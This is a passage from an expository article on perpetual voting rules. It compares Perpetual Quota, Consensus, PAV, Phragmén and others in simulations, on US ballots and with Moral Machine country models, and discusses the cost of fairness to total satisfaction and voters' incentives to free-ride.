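| Rule | Lower quota compliance | Equality of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetual Quota | Among the best two | Among the best two |
| Unit-Cost | Among the best two | In between |
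| Consensus | Good | Among the best two |
| Reset | Good | In between |
| PAV, Nash | Good | Poor |
| AV, Equality, random serial dictatorship | Poor | Poor |

Perpetual Quota was the only rule near the top on both measures. The visible differences between the rules are statistically significant, but with 10,000 runs even a small difference would be.

Some of these results follow from the way the rules work. Perpetual Quota gives voters weight according to how far they are behind their quota, and lower quota compliance counts the voters who are not behind theirs. Consensus has a similar connection with influence. When an option wins, each supporter's influence rises by 1 divided by the number of supporters, and Consensus deducts n times that amount from their weight. As long as every supporter of a winner has a positive weight, a voter's weight after t rounds is

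αₜ₊₁(i) = 1 + t − n × inflₜ(i).

Voters with less influence therefore have more weight in the next round. PAV and Nash use only the number of wins, regardless of how many people shared each one, which may be why they did worse on influence. Perpetual Quota's good result on influence is more impressive because its formula doesn't include influence.

The sizes of the two groups also matter, because a test with groups of 14 and six voters suits both Reset and Unit-Cost. Both rules did well on lower quota compliance, although they fail simple proportionality. If the two groups always voted as blocs, Reset would give the larger one two rounds out of every three, which after 20 rounds makes 14 to 6, exactly proportional to their sizes. With groups of 12 and eight, Reset would alternate between them and give each ten rounds. Unit-Cost is also proportional when there are only two blocs.

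Lackner repeated the experiment with more groups, more voters, longer sequences, larger ballots and other ways of placing the voters. Perpetual Quota did best in most of these versions, and AV, Equality and random serial dictatorship did badly in almost all of them. The order of the other rules changed considerably, so Unit-Cost's lead over PAV on lower quota compliance in the main experiment is only weak evidence that it does better in general.

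Perpetual Quota does well in the simulation even though it has unbounded dry spells and fails both quotas for closed groups. The earlier examples of these failures mostly depend on changing alliances, and the simulated voters' positions never change. The simulation is therefore good evidence about a group with stable camps, but it doesn't test how the rule would treat a group whose alliances shift.

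### Why random serial dictatorship did badly

Random serial dictatorship, which Lackner included for comparison, relies on chance instead of the history. In each round, it does the following:

1. It puts the voters in a random order and starts with the full list of options.
2. The first voter removes every option they don't approve.
3. Each later voter does the same with the options that are left. A voter who approves none of them changes nothing.
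4. The last remaining option wins. If several are left at the end, the rule picks one of them at random.

For example, suppose the first friend approves French and Italian food, the second only Indian, and the third only Italian. The first friend leaves French and Italian on the list, the second changes nothing, and the third removes French, so Italian wins.

In the dinner example, whoever comes first decides the dinner, so each dinner has a 60% chance of being French and a 40% chance of being Indian. These are the right shares on average, but a group gets only one sequence of dinners. Over ten dinners, there is about a 25% chance of exactly six French dinners and a 17% chance that the Indian camp gets two or fewer.

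Lackner suggests that the rule may have done badly because 20 rounds are too few for the luck to even out. The dinner example supports this for the camps' shares, but not for lower quota compliance:

| Dinners | Standard deviation of the Indian share | Chance that the Indian camp has less than its quota |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 percentage points | 38% |
| 100 | 5 percentage points | 46% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 percentage points | 49% |

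Over a long sequence, the Indian share settles close to 40%, but the camp is still about as likely to be slightly below its quota as above it. Lower quota compliance ignores the size of a shortfall, so more rounds would make influence more equal without fixing the compliance score. This fits Lackner's finding that the rule also did poorly in almost all the other versions of the experiment, which included longer sequences.

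Short sequences are hardest on voters with few allies. If one of 20 voters never agrees with anyone else, their proportional share of 20 rounds is one win. Under random serial dictatorship, they win a round only if they are drawn first, and they have a 36% chance of never being drawn first in 20 rounds. The rule cannot guarantee anyone a win within a fixed number of rounds, and it fails simple proportionality because its results are proportional only in the long run. It does meet Lackner's requirement that unanimous decisions not affect later ones.

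### Four kinds of electorate

Chandak and colleagues used the same kind of map with 50 rounds and more options. In one version, 20 voters choose from 20 options per round, and in two others, 50 voters choose from 40. With only five options, as in Lackner's main experiment, there is a 24% chance that none falls in the smaller group's quarter of the map, in which case its members have to approve something further away. With 20 options, this chance is 0.3%, so the two groups have less reason to approve the same options.

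The study covers seven rules. Phragmén, the Method of Equal Shares and PAV all have guarantees for groups of voters who agree. Perpetual Quota and Consensus are included because they did well in Lackner's simulation. AV and a rota in which voters take turns serve as baselines. When voters' remaining budgets under Equal Shares can't cover any option, Phragmén decides the remaining rounds. PAV has an advantage because it is the only offline rule.

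For each rule, Chandak and colleagues report the average share of rounds that voters win, the share at the 25th percentile, and a Gini coefficient for inequality in satisfaction. Lackner's Gini coefficient measures inequality in influence, so the two are not comparable. Chandak and colleagues left out the lowest individual satisfaction because it was often zero, so their figures don't show how often each rule left a voter without a single win.

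These are the averages over 1,000 runs with 20 voters, a third of them in one group and two thirds in the other:

| Rule | Average share of rounds won | Share at the 25th percentile | Gini coefficient of satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV | 49% | 1% | 0.41 |
| PAV (offline) | 44% | 25% | 0.20 |
| Phragmén | 42% | 22% | 0.21 |
| Equal Shares | 40% | 21% | 0.22 |
| Perpetual Quota | 39% | 20% | 0.20 |
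| Consensus | 38% | 21% | 0.19 |
| Rota | 31% | 16% | 0.21 |

Using any of the five proportional rules instead of AV matters far more here than which of the five is used. The average differs by three rounds out of 50 between PAV and Consensus. Voters at the 25th percentile win almost no rounds under AV, but at least ten under each of the five.

The rota has the same Gini coefficient as Phragmén, but the average voter wins only 31% of the rounds under the rota, compared with 42% under Phragmén. A low coefficient can mean that everyone does equally badly. The rota ignores all ballots but one, so it misses many options that would have pleased other voters as well.

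The benefit of the proportional rules depends on how the voters are divided. The ranges in this table cover the five proportional rules, again with 20 voters:

| Groups | 25th percentile, AV | 25th percentile, proportional rules | Gini, AV | Gini, proportional rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% and 67% | 1% | 20–25% | 0.41 | 0.19–0.22 |
| 20%, 20%, 20% and 40% | 3% | 15–18% | 0.54 | 0.17–0.18 |
| 20% and 80% | 13% | 25–28% | 0.25 | 0.17–0.19 |
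| 40% and 60%, close together | 21% | 27–30% | 0.27 | 0.14–0.19 |

The gap is narrowest when the two groups are close together, because they often like the same options. It shrinks further when voters approve more options. In one version, 50 voters approve everything up to three times as far away as their closest option, or about 7.5 of the 40 options. With the two nearby groups, the share at the 25th percentile is then 36% under AV and 38% to 43% under the proportional rules. AV and PAV both satisfy the average voter in 67% of rounds.

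Among the proportional rules, PAV usually has the highest average satisfaction, followed by Phragmén, Equal Shares, and Lackner's two recommended rules, Perpetual Quota and Perpetual Consensus. But when the groups are close together, these two rules have the lowest Gini coefficients, at 0.14 compared with 0.19 for the other three. The satisfaction ranking can't be checked against Lackner's simulation, which didn't measure average satisfaction or include Phragmén, which was not yet a perpetual voting rule.

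### Ballots from US elections

Researchers can also test the rules on real ballots instead of simulated voters. US voters often decide dozens of contests on the same day, from federal offices to local yes-or-no questions, and some counties publish anonymous records of each complete ballot. Chandak and colleagues collected these records from 15 counties in California and Colorado for the 2020 and 2022 elections. They treated each contest as a round and each voting district as a separate group.

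Shasta County in California supplied 41 districts, with an average of 32 contests and 1,682 voters. Fourteen Colorado counties supplied another 169. The study leaves out districts with more than 10,000 voters because the computer could not finish the PAV calculation in a reasonable time. AV stands for the existing system, since in both cases the option with the most votes wins. The averages for 2022 are as follows:

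| Rule | Shasta: average | Shasta: 25th percentile | Shasta: Gini | Colorado: average | Colorado: 25th percentile | Colorado: Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV | 60% | 25% | 0.22 | 58% | 24% | 0.24 |
| PAV (offline) | 58% | 34% | 0.16 | 57% | 29% | 0.20 |
| Equal Shares | 57% | 31% | 0.18 | 55% | 28% | 0.21 |
| Phragmén | 55% | 34% | 0.14 | 54% | 30% | 0.17 |
| Perpetual Quota | 54% | 35% | 0.13 | 53% | 31% | 0.16 |
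| Consensus | 54% | 35% | 0.13 | 53% | 31% | 0.16 |
| Rota | 50% | 33% | 0.14 | 51% | 28% | 0.17 |

In a typical Shasta district with 32 contests, PAV would raise the number of approved winners for a voter at the 25th percentile from about eight to eleven, while the average voter would lose less than one. Perpetual Quota and Consensus produce slightly more equal results but a lower average. The differences are smaller than in most of the simulations, partly because AV already leaves fewer of these voters without any approved winners.

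This is the best available evidence that real preferences leave room for more proportional results, but the exercise is artificial. Each district decides every contest alone, so two neighbouring districts could choose different people for the same state office. The satisfaction count weights a seat on a local board the same as a seat in Congress. Chandak and colleagues also reduced contests for several board seats to a single winner. Finally, the contests have no natural order, but an online rule has to take them in one, and a different order can produce different winners.

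People filled in these ballots knowing that each contest would be decided separately, and they might have voted differently under a rule that takes past wins into account. They mostly voted for one candidate per contest, as the election rules required, so we can't tell from the records who else they would have accepted. Chandak and colleagues call for much more analysis before anyone draws conclusions about political elections.

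### Votes cast by models of 197 countries

In their third experiment, Chandak and colleagues replaced the voters with models. This approach, called virtual democracy, is meant for groups that face too many decisions to vote on each one, or must decide too quickly to hold a vote. A model learns each member's preferences from a sample of their choices and predicts how they would vote. A simpler method is to train a single model on everybody's choices, but this may give too little weight to minorities.

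The data came from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors said what a self-driving car should do when an accident is unavoidable. The car can stay in its lane or swerve, and each choice injures a different group of people. Several million answers are public, but each visitor gave only about 13, too few to train a good model of one person. Chandak and colleagues therefore trained one model for each of the 197 countries with more than 100 answers. Each model scores the options on their features, and the country counts as approving those with the highest scores. For comparison, a combined model was trained on 100 answers per country, and the option it scored highest was selected in each round.

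Each run had 100 rounds. In one set of runs, the options were a random selection from a pool of 240,000. In another, they came from the 500 options that the countries' models ranked most differently. These are the averages over 1,000 runs with 100 options per round, when each country approves only its favourite:

| Rule | Random options: average | Random options: 25th percentile | Disputed options: average | Disputed options: 25th percentile | Disputed options: Gini |
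|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV | 92% | 68% | 83% | 36% | 0.16 |
| Combined model | 91% | 67% | 83% | 36% | 0.17 |
| PAV (offline) | 91% | 68% | 76% | 39% | 0.15 |
| Phragmén | 91% | 67% | 75% | 38% | 0.15 |
| Equal Shares | 90% | 68% | 74% | 37% | 0.15 |
| Perpetual Quota | 89% | 68% | 74% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Consensus | 86% | 64% | 64% | 37% | 0.15 |
| Rota | 59% | 42% | 48% | 21% | 0.18 |

With random options, the countries mostly agree, and all the rules except the rota perform about the same. Consensus even does slightly worse than AV at the 25th percentile.

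With disputed options, the combined model behaves much like AV, making the same choice in 87% of rounds. It agrees less often with the proportional rules, from 61% of rounds for Consensus to 76% for PAV. The model mostly follows the majority rather than blending the countries' views in proportion, even though its training data included the same number of answers from every country.

The proportional rules improve on this less than the study's text suggests. Chandak and colleagues describe the rules' Gini coefficients as "much smaller", but they average 0.15, compared with 0.16 for AV and 0.17 for the combined model. At the 25th percentile, the gain over AV is between one and four rounds in 100. When there are 50 options and each country approves every option with an above-average score, Consensus falls one point below AV.

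A likely reason is that even the disputed options cause limited disagreement. The average share of rounds that voters win equals the average share of voters who approve the winner, so AV's 83% means that 83% of countries approved the most popular option in an average round. With majorities that large, a proportional rule can let the minority win only a few rounds, and in those rounds many countries do not approve the winner.

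The result about the combined model seems more important than the differences between the voting rules, because it shows that balanced training data does not by itself lead to proportional decisions. But the voters in this experiment are whole countries, each with one vote regardless of population, and a minority within a country may have no effect on that country's model. Chandak and colleagues chose the dataset because it was convenient and allowed comparison with earlier work. They don't consider the ethics of self-driving cars a promising use of their rules.

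### What people consider a fair outcome

In *Justified Representation for Perpetual Voting* (2021), Bulteau and colleagues studied whether people want proportional decisions, which none of these experiments tests. They asked 190 ordinary people, in the role of potential voters, which outcomes they found desirable in simple examples of perpetual voting.

The aim was to compare their answers with the paper's formal guarantees. These include PJR and a weaker version, justified representation, which guarantees one decision to a large enough group of voters who agree. The paper defines two variants for voters whose preferences stay the same and four for those whose preferences change.

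About half of the 190 participants had ideas of fairness that matched this framework, which suggests that the guarantees of proportional rules reflect how some people think about fairness. But these participants interpreted fairness in different ways, so support for any single guarantee may have been lower. Even if the participants were a random sample of the public, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, so the study can't establish whether a majority agrees with the framework.

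People may also judge an example differently from a result that affects them. Someone may think that six French dinners and four Indian ones are fair, then object when their own favourite loses despite having the most votes. A person who has just lost five times may care more about the next decision than about proportional shares.

### From experiments to actual groups

There is little evidence from groups that use a perpetual voting rule for their own decisions, and the experiments cannot show how voters would react to the results. Simulated voters keep voting however often they lose, and the voters in California and Colorado filled in their whole ballot before they knew any of the results. In a real club or department, members who keep losing may stop coming, and members of the majority may change how they vote once they notice that winning reduces their weight.

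*Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* finds that perpetual voting rules become less fair when some voters are absent, so attendance alone could change the results. A useful field trial would let similar groups use either AV or a perpetual rule for a year or more, and record who votes, who wins and who leaves. Researchers should also ask members whether they understand why an option with fewer votes sometimes wins. A rule like Perpetual Quota might do less well on that question than it did in the simulations, because voters can't work out their own weight until all the ballots are in.

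## How much immediate satisfaction does long-run fairness cost?

When a rule picks anything but the most popular option, fewer people get what they want in that round. The usual measure of this loss is utilitarian welfare, the sum of all voters' satisfaction. If each approval of a winner counts as one, this sum can also be added up round by round:

total satisfaction = the sum, over all rounds, of the number of voters who approve the winner.

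Each choice affects only its own round's number, and AV maximizes that number in every round, so no other sequence can have a higher total. A fairer rule can match AV's total only by choosing among options tied for first place. This happens in the four-voter example from the introduction, where the sequences a, a, a, a and a, c, a, d both have a total of 7.

In the dinner example, a French dinner adds 3 to total satisfaction and an Indian dinner adds 2. The total is therefore 30 under AV, 26 under Consensus and 25 under Reset. Each change from French to Indian lowers the total by 1, because three people lose a win and two people gain one. The friends could track this loss by comparing the winner's approvals each week with those of the most popular option.

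### Two fixed groups

Suppose a share α of the voters, at least half, always want one option, and the rest always want another. AV satisfies αn voters in each of the T rounds. A proportional sequence satisfies αn voters in αT rounds and (1 − α)n voters in the other (1 − α)T rounds. Dividing its total by AV's gives the share that remains:

(α² + (1 − α)²) / α = 2α − 2 + 1/α.

The derivative, 2 − 1/α², is zero at α = 1/√2, or about 71%. The remaining share is lowest at this point, at 2√2 − 2, or about 83%. Alternating between the groups, as Perpetual Equality does, keeps only 1/(2α):

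| Majority's share of the voters | 50% | 60% | 71% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AV's total under proportional choice | 100% | 87% | 83% | 85% | 91% | 99% |
| Share of AV's total under alternation | 100% | 83% | 70% | 63% | 56% | 51% |

Proportional choice lowers total satisfaction only slightly when the groups are nearly equal in size, because almost as many people are satisfied when the minority wins a round. The loss is also small when the minority is tiny, because it wins very few rounds. Alternation gives even a tiny minority half the rounds, so it can reduce total satisfaction by almost half.

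### When most voters have nothing in common

The 17% limit on the loss applies only when there are two groups. Suppose 100 voters make 100 decisions. Ten of them always approve the same option, and each of the other 90 always approves an option of their own. Under AV, the ten win every round, for a total satisfaction of 10 × 100 = 1,000. Under proportional choice, the ten win ten rounds and each of the others wins one, so the total is 10 × 10 + 90 = 190, a loss of 81%.

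With a bloc of √n voters, AV satisfies √n voters per round, while proportional choice satisfies 2 − 1/√n on average. The first number grows with the electorate and the second stays below 2, so no fixed percentage limits the loss. Blocs of other sizes cost less:

| Size of the bloc, out of 100 voters | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total under AV | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
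| Total under proportional choice | 102 | 120 | 190 | 480 | 2,550 |
| Share that remains | 51% | 24% | 19% | 24% | 51% |

A smaller bloc gives AV less of an advantage to begin with, and a larger one keeps more of the rounds.

The loss of satisfaction from long-run fairness can be much smaller on real ballots. On the US election ballots that Chandak and colleagues collected, average satisfaction was almost as high under PAV as under AV.

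### The price of a guarantee

Teh measures the worst possible loss for several guarantees. For a given set of ballots, the price of a guarantee is the highest total of any sequence, divided by the highest total of any sequence that meets the guarantee. A price of 1 means that the guarantee does not lower the highest total, and a price of 5 means that the best sequence that meets it reaches a fifth of AV's total. In the dinner example, the price of PJR or EJR is 30/26, or about 1.15. The price for n voters and T rounds is the highest ratio that any set of ballots can produce.

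Teh assumes that nobody submits a blank ballot, since rounds in which nobody approves anything could inflate the ratio. Teh also concentrates on sequences with at least as many rounds as voters. In shorter sequences, a single voter's claim rounds down to zero, so the guarantees can be met even if some voters never get anything they approved.

The study covers PJR, EJR, the stronger EJR+ and the weaker justified representation (JR), which requires only one win for a group that can claim one or more decisions. With n voters and n rounds, each of the four can reduce satisfaction by a factor of at least ½√n. As in the example with 100 voters, this is because every voter can claim a win, and the 90 who agree with nobody each need a separate round.

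The guarantees differ in longer sequences. JR still requires only one win for each of the 90, so they take up 90 rounds out of 100 or out of 10,000, and the bloc can have the rest. Under PJR, EJR and EJR+, their claims grow with the number of rounds. For 100 voters, the prices are as follows:

| Rounds | Price of JR | Price of PJR, EJR and EJR+ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.26 | at least 5.26 |
| 200 | 1.68 | at least 5.26 |
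| 1,000 | 1.09 | at least 5.26 |
| 10,000 | 1.01 | at least 5.26 |

The figures for JR come from the formula T/(T − n + 2√n − 1). Teh proves that the price is never higher than this by constructing a sequence that gives every voter a win:

1. Set aside the n rounds in which the most popular option has the fewest approvals. Choose the most popular option in all the other rounds.
2. Let q be the highest number of approvals for any option in the n rounds set aside. In the q rounds with the best-supported options, choose those options. One of these winners has q supporters, so at most n − q voters are still without a win.
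3. Exactly n − q rounds remain. Use them to give each of these voters an option they approve.
4. If the best option in any round of step 3 had at most r approvals, the n rounds together keep at least 1/r + (r − 1)/n of their maximum. This share is lowest when r = √n, where it equals (2√n − 1)/n.
5. Because these rounds had the fewest approvals, they account for at most n/T of AV's total. The longer the sequence, the less there is to lose.

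Teh's only general upper bound for the three stronger guarantees is n. This bound holds because a round can satisfy at most n voters, and some sequence that meets the guarantee satisfies at least one voter in every round. With 100 voters and 1,000 rounds, the price of EJR is therefore between 5.26 and 100. It cannot reach 100, because AV would then have to satisfy every voter in every round, and a sequence that does so meets all the guarantees without any loss of satisfaction. It is not known how far below 100 the true price is.

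### A smaller promise to each voter

*Temporal Elections* (Elkind, Neoh and Teh, 2024) studies an individual guarantee that each voter wins at least 1/n of the rounds in which they approve something, rounded down. With five friends and ten dinners, each friend must win at least two. Eight French dinners and two Indian ones are enough, for a total of 28 wins, because the guarantee doesn't increase when two friends want the same food.

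If none of the n voters submits a blank ballot, the price of this guarantee is at most n/(2√n − 1) for any number of rounds. Ballots like those in the example with 100 voters reach this limit whenever √n is a whole number. The limit is about 1.4 for five voters, 2.5 for 20 and 5.3 for 100, so small groups risk much less than large ones.

These figures assume that the group picks the best sequence that meets the guarantee. Elkind and colleagues also calculate a "strong price", which assumes the worst one. It is 2n − 1 when every voter can claim at least one win, and unlimited otherwise. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum share doesn't prevent bad decisions. For example, suppose five friends all want pizza at each of nine dinners. Each can claim only 9/5 of a win, rounded down to one, so one pizza dinner and eight dinners that nobody likes would meet the guarantee.

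Finding the sequence with the highest total that meets the guarantee can take a computer a very long time. Even deciding whether any sequence that meets it matches AV's total is NP-complete, so there is probably no efficient way to determine, for every group, whether fairness would lower its total. For JR and the stronger group guarantees, Teh shows that no efficient method can always get arbitrarily close to the highest total unless P = NP.

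The NP-completeness proof for the group guarantees uses one option with four supporters and many options with three. Each round that goes to a three-supporter option lowers total satisfaction by one, so the best sequence serves all the remaining groups in as few rounds as possible. This is as hard as choosing sets of three that cover every item in a list exactly once. Finding the best sequence becomes manageable when there are only a few kinds of voter. For example, a club with 1,000 members could find its best JR sequence if it had four factions and the members within each faction always voted alike.

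### Helping the worst-off voter

Egalitarian welfare is the number of wins of the voter who has the fewest. In the dinner example, it is 0 under AV, 4 under Consensus and 5 under Reset. Reset scores highest on this measure even though it has the lowest total of the three.

The standard does not account for group size. Suppose nine of ten voters always want one option and the tenth always wants another. Over ten rounds, the worst-off voter can win at most five times, which requires giving the tenth voter half the decisions. The total number of wins across all voters is then 50, compared with 82 for a proportional sequence and 90 for AV.

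Elkind and colleagues prove that the individual guarantee has an egalitarian price of exactly 1. When there are no blank ballots, this follows because a rota gives everyone at least T/n wins, rounded down. The best sequence for the worst-off voter must do at least as well, so it meets the guarantee for everybody. Guarantees for groups can have a higher egalitarian price. In the example with ten voters, PJR and EJR require nine wins for the nine who agree, so the tenth voter gets one win instead of five.

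Maximizing only the lowest satisfaction also leaves many sequences tied. Suppose that in each of four rounds, 66 of 100 voters want a, 33 want b and one wants c. Any sequence that includes all three options gives everyone at least one win, whichever option wins the remaining round. *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (2023) describes the leximin rule, which breaks such ties by making the second-lowest satisfaction as high as possible, then the third-lowest, and so on. Here it chooses a twice and b and c once each. This is better for the 66, though a single voter still gets a quarter of the decisions.

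AV's total is easy to maximise, but Elkind and colleagues show that deciding whether every voter can win at least once is NP-complete. One of their proofs turns a logical formula into a series of votes. Each round stands for a variable, and its two options are "true" and "false". Each voter stands for a clause, approves the values that would make that clause true, and submits a blank ballot in rounds whose variable isn't in the clause. Everyone can win at least once exactly when some assignment of values makes the whole formula true, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is a standard hard problem.

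That proof needs blank ballots. Without them, the task is easy when each round has two options and there are enough rounds. In each round, the group can choose the option approved by more of the voters who have not yet won, which gives at least half of them a win. With 20 voters, at most ten are left after one round, then five, two, one and none, so five rounds are enough. Elkind and colleagues give the number of rounds for n voters as log₂ n, rounded up, but a group whose size is a power of two may need one more, since two voters who want opposite things, for example, cannot both win in a single round.

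For small groups, an integer program can find the best minimum, and for short sequences, a computer can try every sequence of choices. With five options, there are about ten million sequences of ten rounds, but 95 trillion of 20. Both methods also need every ballot in advance. For an online rule, which decides each round without seeing later ballots, Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove the closest equivalent, limits on total losses that depend on how often voters conflict.

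### Can a fair rule leave everyone worse off?

A sequence is Pareto efficient if no other sequence would give somebody more wins without giving anyone fewer. AV is always efficient because it maximizes total wins, and any such improvement would raise that total. Chandak and colleagues prove that offline PAV is efficient too, because it maximizes the PAV score, which any such improvement would also raise. The faster local search may stop before it reaches the best score, so its result is not guaranteed to be efficient.

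Phragmén and the Method of Equal Shares can both be inefficient. In the earlier example with seven voters, two voters each miss out on a win under either rule, and nobody gains from it.

An online rule can even leave everyone worse off. Suppose three friends have nine dinners together, and the one who wants curry changes every three dinners:

| | Friend 1 | Friend 2 | Friend 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
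| Dinners 1 to 3 | Pizza | Pizza | Curry |
| Dinners 4 to 6 | Pizza | Curry | Pizza |
| Dinners 7 to 9 | Curry | Pizza | Pizza |
| Wins under AV | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Wins under Phragmén | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Phragmén chooses pizza twice and curry once in every block of three dinners, after which everyone's load is equal again and the process repeats. Consensus produces the same totals. AV chooses pizza all nine times, which gives each friend one more win than under Phragmén or Consensus. Offline PAV would also choose pizza all nine times, because this gives the highest possible total of wins and divides them equally.

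After three dinners, an online rule has no information about whether friend 3 will be in the minority next time. If the later ballots had been the same as the first three, friend 3 would have lost all nine dinners under AV but won three under Phragmén. The group gives up a win to protect anyone who turns out to be in a permanent minority. In a group whose majorities change often, that protection may not be worth the lost win, which fits Guinier's view that majority rule is fair as long as majorities shift.

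### Is the total the right measure?

A supporter of perpetual voting can reply that total satisfaction is the wrong measure when the same people always lose, because it counts a person's first win the same as their hundredth and allows gains for others to offset repeated losses. Lackner and Maly give the example of colleagues who regularly have to agree on a meeting time, and consider it unacceptable if the same colleague has to compromise every time.

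Whether long-run fairness reduces satisfaction, and by how much, depends on how much each win counts. If wins have the same declining values as in PAV, the dinner example scores 8.8 under AV, 11.4 under Reset and 11.5 under Consensus. In the example with 100 voters and a bloc of ten, AV scores 52 and proportional choice scores 119. But choosing these values already favours spreading wins, and nobody has shown that a tenth French dinner is worth only a tenth as much as the first. Teh uses the plain sum because measures that already penalise inequality would make it harder to see how much satisfaction is lost under proportionality.

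The objection to using the sum is also stronger in some groups than in others. In the dinner example, each Indian dinner takes a win from three people to give one to two, who would otherwise never get their choice. In the example with 100 voters, each round that goes to a lone voter takes a win from ten people. Over 100 rounds, the bloc's members drop from 100 wins each to ten so that the other 90 voters can have one each. Someone who accepts the first trade could reasonably hesitate over the second, even though both follow from the same principle of proportional shares.

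Some decisions distribute burdens instead of benefits, as when a project helps society but harms the people affected. Hazon and colleagues cite research on these "public chores" in which proportionality and equal treatment were either hard to define or reduced total welfare. The figures for restaurants and meeting times therefore may not apply to a group that shares out unpleasant duties.

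## Can voters gain by misreporting what they approve?

A rule that gives more weight to voters who lost earlier decisions also gives voters a reason to seem as if they lost. The simplest way to do this is free-riding, which means withholding approval from an option they like because it will win anyway.

### Hiding approval of a sure winner

Suppose four friends use Perpetual PAV to choose the food for two dinners together. A voter's weight is 1 before their first win and 1/2 after it. All four would be happy with pizza at the first dinner. At the second, friends 1 and 2 want sushi, while friends 3 and 4 want curry. Ties go to the option first in the alphabet.

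If everyone votes honestly, pizza wins the first dinner and all the weights fall to 1/2. Sushi and curry then tie for the second dinner, and the tie goes to curry. Suppose instead that friend 1 approves only Thai food at the first dinner. Pizza still wins by 3 to 1, but this counts as a loss for friend 1, whose weight stays at 1. Sushi then wins the second dinner by 1.5 to 1. Friend 1 likes both dinners, and friends 3 and 4 miss out on curry.

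The same lie works under all nine of the main rules except approval voting (AV):

| Rule | Friend 1's weight at the second dinner | Weight of each other friend | Sushi | Curry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 (wins tie) |
| PAV | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Unit-Cost, Reset | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Consensus | 2 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| Equality | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| Quota | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |

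Perpetual Nash also chooses sushi, because curry would leave friend 1 without a recorded win. Under Perpetual Phragmén, the other three friends share the load for pizza, so sushi wins with a lower score (2/3) than curry (5/6).

Lackner considers this problem inherent in the idea of fairness over time. A rule can use only the ballots, so it cannot compensate people who really lost without also compensating people who pretend they did. AV avoids the problem because it doesn't compensate voters for past losses.

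The size of the gain depends on what Lackner calls the "price of winning", which is very high under Perpetual Reset. Suppose one of ten voters has lost six rounds in a row and has a weight of 7. If all ten like the same option in the next round, an honest ballot resets this voter's weight to 1. Hiding the approval raises it to 8, which is almost as much as the combined weight of the other nine voters, who have 1 each.

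Under Perpetual Quota, a unanimous decision leaves each honest voter's quota minus recorded wins unchanged. A voter who instead approves only an option nobody else likes raises their own figure by 1/n and lowers everyone else's by 1/n. The resulting gap is 0.2 with ten voters and 0.02 with 100. The liar can gain more by approving a popular runner-up. If five of the other nine voters also approve it, the liar's quota rises by 0.6 without a recorded win. The gain from lying therefore isn't always small, even when an honest win would reduce a voter's figure by little or nothing.

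### When free-riding backfires

Lackner, Maly and Nardi prove in *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* that voters can exploit every rule in two families except AV, whether the rule decides round by round or has all the ballots in advance. The first family, the Thiele rules, weights voters by their number of wins and includes Perpetual PAV. The second sorts voters from least to most satisfied and attaches a weight to each position. It includes the leximin rule, whose round-by-round version picks the same winners as Perpetual Equality.

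However, a successful lie changes who has weight later on, and this can hurt the liar. Lackner, Maly and Nardi prove that free-riding can backfire under every round-by-round Thiele rule other than AV. A case with six voters shows how this happens under Perpetual PAV:

| Round | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Voter 6 | Winner if all are honest | Winner if voter 1 hides a in round 1 |
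|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a | a | a | a | a | a | a |
| 2 | b | b | b | a | a | a | a (tie) | b |
| 3 | b | b | c | a | a | d | b | a |
| 4 | b | c | b | a | d | a | b | a (tie) |

If voter 1 votes honestly, they like the winner in rounds 1, 3 and 4. If they lie, they also like the winner in round 2, but not in the last two rounds. The extra win lowers the weights of voters 2 and 3, whose support voter 1 needs later, and leaves voters 4, 5 and 6 with more weight than they would have had if voter 1 had been honest.

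Under the offline leximin rule, free-riding sometimes helps a voter and never hurts them. Lackner, Maly and Nardi leave open whether the same is true of other offline rules.

To estimate how often free-riding lowers a voter's own satisfaction, one study simulated 1,000 sequences with 20 voters, 20 rounds and four options per round. Voters and options were random points in a square, and voters approved the closest option and any other that was at most 20% further away. The study tested every case in which a voter could free-ride in a single round. Among the cases that changed the voter's total satisfaction, free-riding reduced it 3.7% of the time on average under Perpetual PAV and 17.2% under round-by-round leximin.

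Lackner, Maly and Nardi call this risk considerable and conclude that free-riding is less tempting than it seems. That is fair for leximin, but the risk seems unlikely to deter a selfish voter under Perpetual PAV, where a lie that makes any difference helps the voter more than 96% of the time.

Other people may be a better deterrent. Lackner, Maly and Nardi point out that in a small group, friends will notice if someone who loves pizza suddenly stops approving it. Free-riding also works only if enough other voters are honest. If all four friends assume pizza will win without their vote and each approves something else, pizza gets no votes.

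### How hard is it to plan?

Under offline Thiele rules other than AV, working out which options win is NP-hard. Even if a voter is told the winning option, it is still NP-hard to determine whether that option would win without the voter's approval. Lackner, Maly and Nardi prove similar results for most of the other family.

Under round-by-round rules, a voter who knows the other ballots can easily check whether an option would win without their support by subtracting their own weight from its score. The long-term effect of free-riding is harder to predict. Under Perpetual PAV, deciding whether some pattern of free-riding would raise a voter's final satisfaction is NP-complete, even when every later ballot is known. In the proof, each choice of whether to free-ride sets one variable of a logical formula to true or false, and the voter gains a win in the last round only if the formula is true.

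These results describe the worst case and offer small groups little protection against misreporting. Over 20 rounds, a voter has only about a million ways to choose when to hide an approval, and a computer can try them all. The main obstacle in practice is that the voter has to decide what to report before later ballots are cast.

### Honest within the round, but not over time

A rule is strategyproof if no voter can increase their true satisfaction by submitting false ballots, whatever the other voters do. AV is strategyproof because approving an option can only help it, and no round affects another. Borodin and Lueger also define a weaker standard, online strategyproofness, which requires only that no voter can turn a loss in the current round into a win by lying, given the past rounds and the other voters' current ballots.

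Phragmén and the Method of Equal Shares both meet the weaker standard. The proof relies on a property that Borodin and Lueger call online independence of irrelevant alternatives: if a voter stops approving a losing option, the winner stays the same. It follows that adding an approval can change the winner only to the newly approved option. Suppose a voter dislikes the current winner and considers a false ballot:

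1. Removing approvals from options the voter likes changes nothing, because those options were losing anyway.
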